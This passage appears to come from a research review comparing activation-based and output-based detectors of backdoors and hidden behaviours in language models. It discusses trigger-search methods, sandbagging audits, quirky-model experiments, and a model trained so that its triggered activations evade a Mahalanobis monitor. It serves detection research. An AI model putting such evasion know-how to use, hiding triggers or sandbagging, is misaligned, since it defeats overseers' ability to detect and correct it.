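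*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares methods with different levels of access on the same set of roughly 800 backdoored models, but it tests how well they find the trigger. One method needs only the model's outputs. It inserts about 24,000 candidate tokens into prompts and ranks them by how often the model misbehaves. This method recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, while three methods that used gradients never did. The test favored the output-based method because the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates. A defender looking for an unknown phrase of several words would not have such a list.

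Studies of other hidden behaviours have compared probes with text-only monitors more directly, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that the results are mixed. For example, probes did at least as well at detecting strategically dishonest answers to unsafe requests, but access to a model's internals did not help an automated auditing agent. Probes usually learn from labelled examples of the behaviour, so their successes do not show that a detector fitted only to trusted data would work.

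*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) comes closest to testing detection on replies that look normal. One team trained models to underperform under certain conditions, and another tried to identify them. Some models underperformed without leaving signs in their answers or written reasoning, and methods that used only text could not detect them reliably. Probes did relatively well, but the first team created behaviours that caused them to raise false alarms.

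## Why a margin appears on some tasks and not on others

For a fixed model, the input determines the activations and the activations determine the output. Activations therefore contain nothing about the input that the input itself lacks. If *Y* is the fact that a detector must find, such as whether a trigger fired, then

I(*Y*; input) ≥ I(*Y*; activations) ≥ I(*Y*; output)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data-processing inequality. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) sums it up as the rule that processing data can only lose information. A detector that reads activations can never beat the best possible detector that reads the input, since that detector could run the model itself. It can beat the best output-based detector, but only if the output has lost something that the activations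 still contain.

A language model's activations lose almost no information about the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different activation vectors at the last token. Two prompts can give the same vector only at exceptional weight values. Random initialization has zero probability of landing on those values, and ordinary training does not move the weights there. Billions of tests on six models found no two prompts with the same vector. The paper's algorithm recovers the exact text from one layer's activations at every position by testing candidate tokens one position at a time.

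The full list of next-token probabilities may also preserve much of this information. But the output-based baselines usually reduce it to one number, such as the probability of "Yes", so part of any margin may come from discarding the rest.

If the text already contains all the information needed for detection, activations can beat a text classifier only if they make that information easier to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which contain the enemy's plans but are useful only to someone who can decrypt them. The paper measures usable information by what a limited family of predictors can extract, so computation can create usable information. Similarly, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that the representations of BERT, an early language model, contain the same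 information about any task as the original sentence but are much more useful in practice.

Suppose two features are each +1 or −1, and an input is anomalous when their product is −1. No linear rule on the two features can separate anomalous inputs from normal ones. If a network computes the product, a threshold on that value is enough to separate them.

Whether information can be read from the activations also depends on the detector. In the biography experiment by Keenan and colleagues, the model must have inferred the user's occupation, but the Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance.

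### Different processes behind the same answer

Activations should have their clearest advantage over outputs when two processes give the same answer. Johnston and colleagues tested this by scoring questions on which Alice and Bob agree separately from those on which they differ:

| Model and detector | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, rephrasing (output-based) | 0.482 | 0.478 |
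| Mistral, Mahalanobis distance | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Mistral, local outlier factor | 0.841 | 0.807 |
| Mistral, quantum entropy (offline) | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Llama, Mahalanobis distance | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Llama, local outlier factor | 0.763 | 0.768 |

A detector that responded only to wrong answers would score about 0.5 in the first column. The activation detectors do about as well there as in the second column, so they must respond to something other than wrong answers. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance beats rephrasing by 0.346 when the answers match and by 0.312 when they differ.

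The small advantage on matching answers is not reliable. It reverses on Mistral with quantum entropy, and EleutherAI's earlier figures for the Mahalanobis distance are almost equal, at 0.866 and 0.856.

Attribution features depend more on the answer in some tasks. With the local outlier factor, EleutherAI's attribution detector scored 0.848 on hemisphere questions with matching answers and 0.940 on those with different answers. This gap makes sense because attribution measures effects on the answer. Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.988 and 0.991 on the same two groups.

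Even so, a detector that picked up only the kind of name in the prompt would do equally well on both groups of questions, so these scores don't prove that a detector has found Bob's faulty rule.

#### Can a detector always tell two processes apart?

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether two processes could be impossible to distinguish in practice, even with full access to the computation. Its main example is the Fermat test for prime numbers, which takes a number *n* and a smaller number *a* and checks whether dividing *a*ⁿ by *n* leaves a remainder of *a*. All primes pass for every choice of *a*, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers.

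The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the Fermat test because 2, 10 and 16 (each factor minus one) all divide 560. Primes pass for a different, simpler reason.

The intermediate steps can reveal the difference. One standard way of computing 2⁵⁶¹ by repeated squaring passes through 2¹⁴⁰, which leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561. The square of 67 leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, only 1 and −1 would have squares that leave a remainder of 1, so 561 cannot be prime. The Rabin–Miller test would catch this because it checks for such square roots. A detector that looked for outliers would miss it because 67 is not an unusual number.

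ARC worries that training might produce something like the Fermat test, with no practical way to find the better test. The post reports no known pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that people could not efficiently tell apart, but it still gives only about a 20% chance that a general principle that distinct mechanisms can be efficiently told apart is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

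### Class separation

Most of the detectors in these experiments look for outliers, so they need the activations of normal and anomalous inputs to lie in different places. Johnston and colleagues measured this with class separation, the squared distance between the centroids (average activation vectors) of the two groups divided by the total variance:

*S* = ‖*μ*Alice − *μ*Bob‖² / Tr(*Σ*)

Here *Σ* is the covariance matrix of both groups together, so Tr(*Σ*) is the total variance. If the centroids are 2 apart, the separation is 4/800 = 0.005 when the total variance is 800, and 4/20 = 0.2 when it is 20.

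No detector did well when the separation of activations, computed for each layer, task and model, was below 0.01. Few did badly when it was above 0.1, with the notable exception of SciQ. EleutherAI had found the same S-shaped relationship between separation and detection performance, and reported that Llama's activations were less separated than Mistral's. This fits Llama's lower detection scores.

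Even a separation of *S* = 0.1 is small, because the difference between the centroids of two equal-sized groups then accounts for only *S*/4, or 2.5%, of the total variance. The Mahalanobis distance can still work well because it scales the difference along each direction by the spread in that direction. If the centroids are 2 apart along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group, they are 20 standard deviations apart, however much the activations vary in other directions.

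Class separation is a crude measure because total variance doesn't show how much activations vary in each direction. EleutherAI found three exceptions to the S-shaped curve relating detection to separation: single layers of Mistral on the population, subtraction and addition tasks, where detection was relatively good despite low separation. A difference concentrated in a direction where activations normally vary little could explain them.

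The measure also misses groups that have the same centre but different spreads. EleutherAI saw a similar pattern in the layer 1 attribution features for the population task, where the anomalous cases varied far more than the normal ones along the main direction of variation but did not form a separate group there.

Class separation describes a detector's success more than it explains it, because it uses the same Alice and Bob labels as the AUROC. A defender without labelled anomalies can't compute it. EleutherAI looked for substitutes in the model's outputs and found only weak ones. Separation measured on the output logits explained 9% of the variation in hidden separation, and the logits' total variance, which needs no labels, explained 21%. Outputs are therefore a poor guide to where activation detectors will work.

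### How strongly the model learned the behaviour

A detector has little to find in a model that hardly changes its behaviour for Bob. EleutherAI's "quirkiness coefficient" measures this change as the smaller of two differences in loss. On Alice's prompts, the difference is the model's loss on Bob's answers minus its loss on Alice's, and on Bob's prompts it is the reverse. A negative coefficient therefore means that the model fails to favour at least one character's answers on that character's prompts.

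Johnston and colleagues describe averaging the differences, which can lead to a different conclusion than taking the minimum. If the differences are 3 for Alice and −0.5 for Bob, the minimum is −0.5 but the average is 1.25. Under averaging, a model that always favours the correct answer could therefore seem to have learned both characters when it had learned only Alice.

EleutherAI found a significant correlation between quirkiness and detection on Llama, and a weaker one on Mistral. The correlation has clear exceptions. Detectors mostly missed sentiment on Llama, although the model had learned it, and caught modular addition on Mistral, which the model had barely learned.

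Much of the Llama correlation may reflect the difference between arithmetic and other tasks. Llama learned all five arithmetic tasks, and the Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.964 on each. Learning the behaviour made little difference on the other tasks, where the average score was 0.516 on the two that Llama learned and 0.471 on the three that it did not.

EleutherAI's plots for Mistral suggest why the sentiment task is difficult. In layer 16, the activations separated true answers from false ones, and partly separated questions the characters agree on from those they disagree on. They did not separate Alice's prompts from Bob's. The model seems to have represented the facts needed for both rules without its activations differing much between the characters at that layer.

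### Shifts between easy and hard questions

The detectors learn what is normal from Alice's easy questions, but class separation is measured only on the hard test questions. A large separation therefore does not help if Alice's hard questions are as far from her easy ones as Bob's hard questions are.

Suppose that along some direction the trusted activations are centred at 0, Alice's hard questions at 5 and Bob's at 1. The two test groups are far apart, but a detector that measures distance from the trusted centre ranks Alice's normal answers as more anomalous than Bob's. If Bob's questions were also at 5 along this direction but differed from Alice's in another, they would be farther from the trusted centre than Alice's, and the detector could still find them.

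This may explain the below-chance scores on SciQ, where the correct answers switch from "true" to "false" between the trusted and test sets. Bob's rule still makes him answer "true" to some test questions, so his wrong answers may look more like the trusted cases than Alice's correct ones do.

The population task has an equally extreme shift. But on Mistral, that shift was mostly in a different direction from the difference between the characters, which may be why detection still worked there.

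### Choice of layer and score

Combining all the layers can hide a signal that is present in only some of them. The next table compares the combined Mahalanobis scores with those from one layer. For each detector, the layer is the same on every task and is the one with the best average across tasks:

| Model and task | Features | All layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, NLI | Activations | 0.568 | 0.726 (layer 25) |
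| Mistral, hemisphere | Activations | 0.988 | 0.796 (layer 25) |
| Llama, population | Activations | 0.491 | 0.621 (layer 10) |
| Llama, SciQ | Activations | 0.365 | 0.517 (layer 10) |
| Llama, sentiment | Attribution | 0.322 | 0.809 (layer 31) |

Some detectors therefore appear to fail partly because the right layer wasn't found. The largest gain is on Llama's sentiment task, where using attribution features from one layer raises the score from well below chance to fairly good. On the hemisphere task, though, using one layer makes Mistral's detector much worse. Choosing the layer also required labelled anomalies. Layer 10 still gives only modest results on Llama's population task.

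Changing the anomaly score usually matters less. Johnston and colleagues found that, across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between the Mahalanobis distance and the count of newly active autoencoder features was 0.99, though on fewer layers. These detectors tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, so their failures probably come more from the activations than from how each detector scores them.

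Two detectors with the same AUROC could miss different inputs. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most activation detectors draw the same distinctions, but testing this would require comparing the detectors' scores on individual questions.

Attribution features add more distinct information. Their AUROCs correlated at only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis distance on activations. In several cases, attribution did modestly better than chance where activations did not, and the reverse was much less common. Even so, the simple combinations that EleutherAI tried on Mistral did not beat activations alone.

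### Backdoors that use ordinary circuits

All these detectors rely on the assumption that abnormal behaviour makes the model's internal state unusual. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It studies the Gaperon language models (1, 8 and 24 billion parameters), whose developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French or German.

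Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads that cause the switch:

1. They gave the model an English passage followed by a fake Latin trigger.
2. They replaced one head's activation with its average activation after the real trigger.
3. They measured how much this raised the probability of continuing in the target language.

To find the heads that normally control the output language, they then replaced activations from English passages with average activations from passages in the target language. For each comparison, they took the ten heads with the largest effects.

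The Jaccard index measures this overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The observed values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads in each set were shared. Chance would give less than 0.01.

The shared heads also behaved similarly on triggered text and ordinary text in the same language. In five of six comparisons, the most strongly shared head's average outputs on the two kinds of text had a cosine similarity of 0.37 to 0.80. The exception was French in the smallest model, at 0.13. Disabling shared heads made German text harder to predict with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models had learned other ways to produce French because their training data contained so much of it.

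They conclude that if backdoors planted in pretraining work through a model's normal machinery, detection based on unusual activations "has a blind spot". In the theory behind functional attribution, Keenan and colleagues give a condition that shows how shared machinery could cause trouble:

*R*² × *A* > 1

*R* measures how much more the trusted inputs overlap with clean inputs than with anomalous ones in the weights they depend on. *A* measures how much more the anomalous inputs depend on weights that barely affect normal behaviour. Shared circuits would lower *R*, and if *R* fell to 0.9, *A* would have to exceed about 1.23 for detection to work. Nobody has measured these quantities for the Gaperon triggers.

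Lasnier and colleagues did not test an anomaly detector either, but some of their results leave open the possibility that one would work. At least four of the ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads. Information about the trigger also formed in the first quarter of the network, before it reached most of the language heads, so a detector that read the early layers might detect it. Detection would also depend on the trusted text, since French activations may look unusual if all of that text is English, but not if it includes ordinary French.

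Other backdoors may behave differently. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier studies in which triggers did produce abnormal activations, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also take over existing circuits. A program that identifies languages would also catch the language switch in the reply, so activations could add little except an earlier warning.

### Correlation and cause

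The correlations on quirky models come from two models and about ten tasks. Layers of the same model on the same task are not independent, so plots with a point for every layer contain much less data than they appear to. The arithmetic tasks also differ from the others in several ways, including their subject matter, how well Llama learned them and how separated the activations were. About ten tasks are too few to show which difference matters most.

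They also explain the detectors' scores better than their margins over output-based baselines. There is no such baseline for Llama, so no one knows whether low separation on Llama also meant a low margin.

Experiments that change one thing at a time would give stronger evidence. Keenan and colleagues came close to this with their DEPLOYMENT backdoor on Gemma. They trained one version with a penalty that made the activations on triggered prompts look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. The backdoor still worked every time, but the detector's AUROC was 0.660, compared with 0.943 on the most thoroughly trained ordinary version. Functional attribution had an AUROC of 1.000 on both versions.

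This comparison supports the idea that distance detectors depend on how separated the activations are, even when the model has learned the behaviour perfectly. It is not fully controlled, because the modified model also saw more training examples and a higher proportion of triggered ones. It also does not measure a margin over output-based baselines, since a text search would detect both versions equally well.
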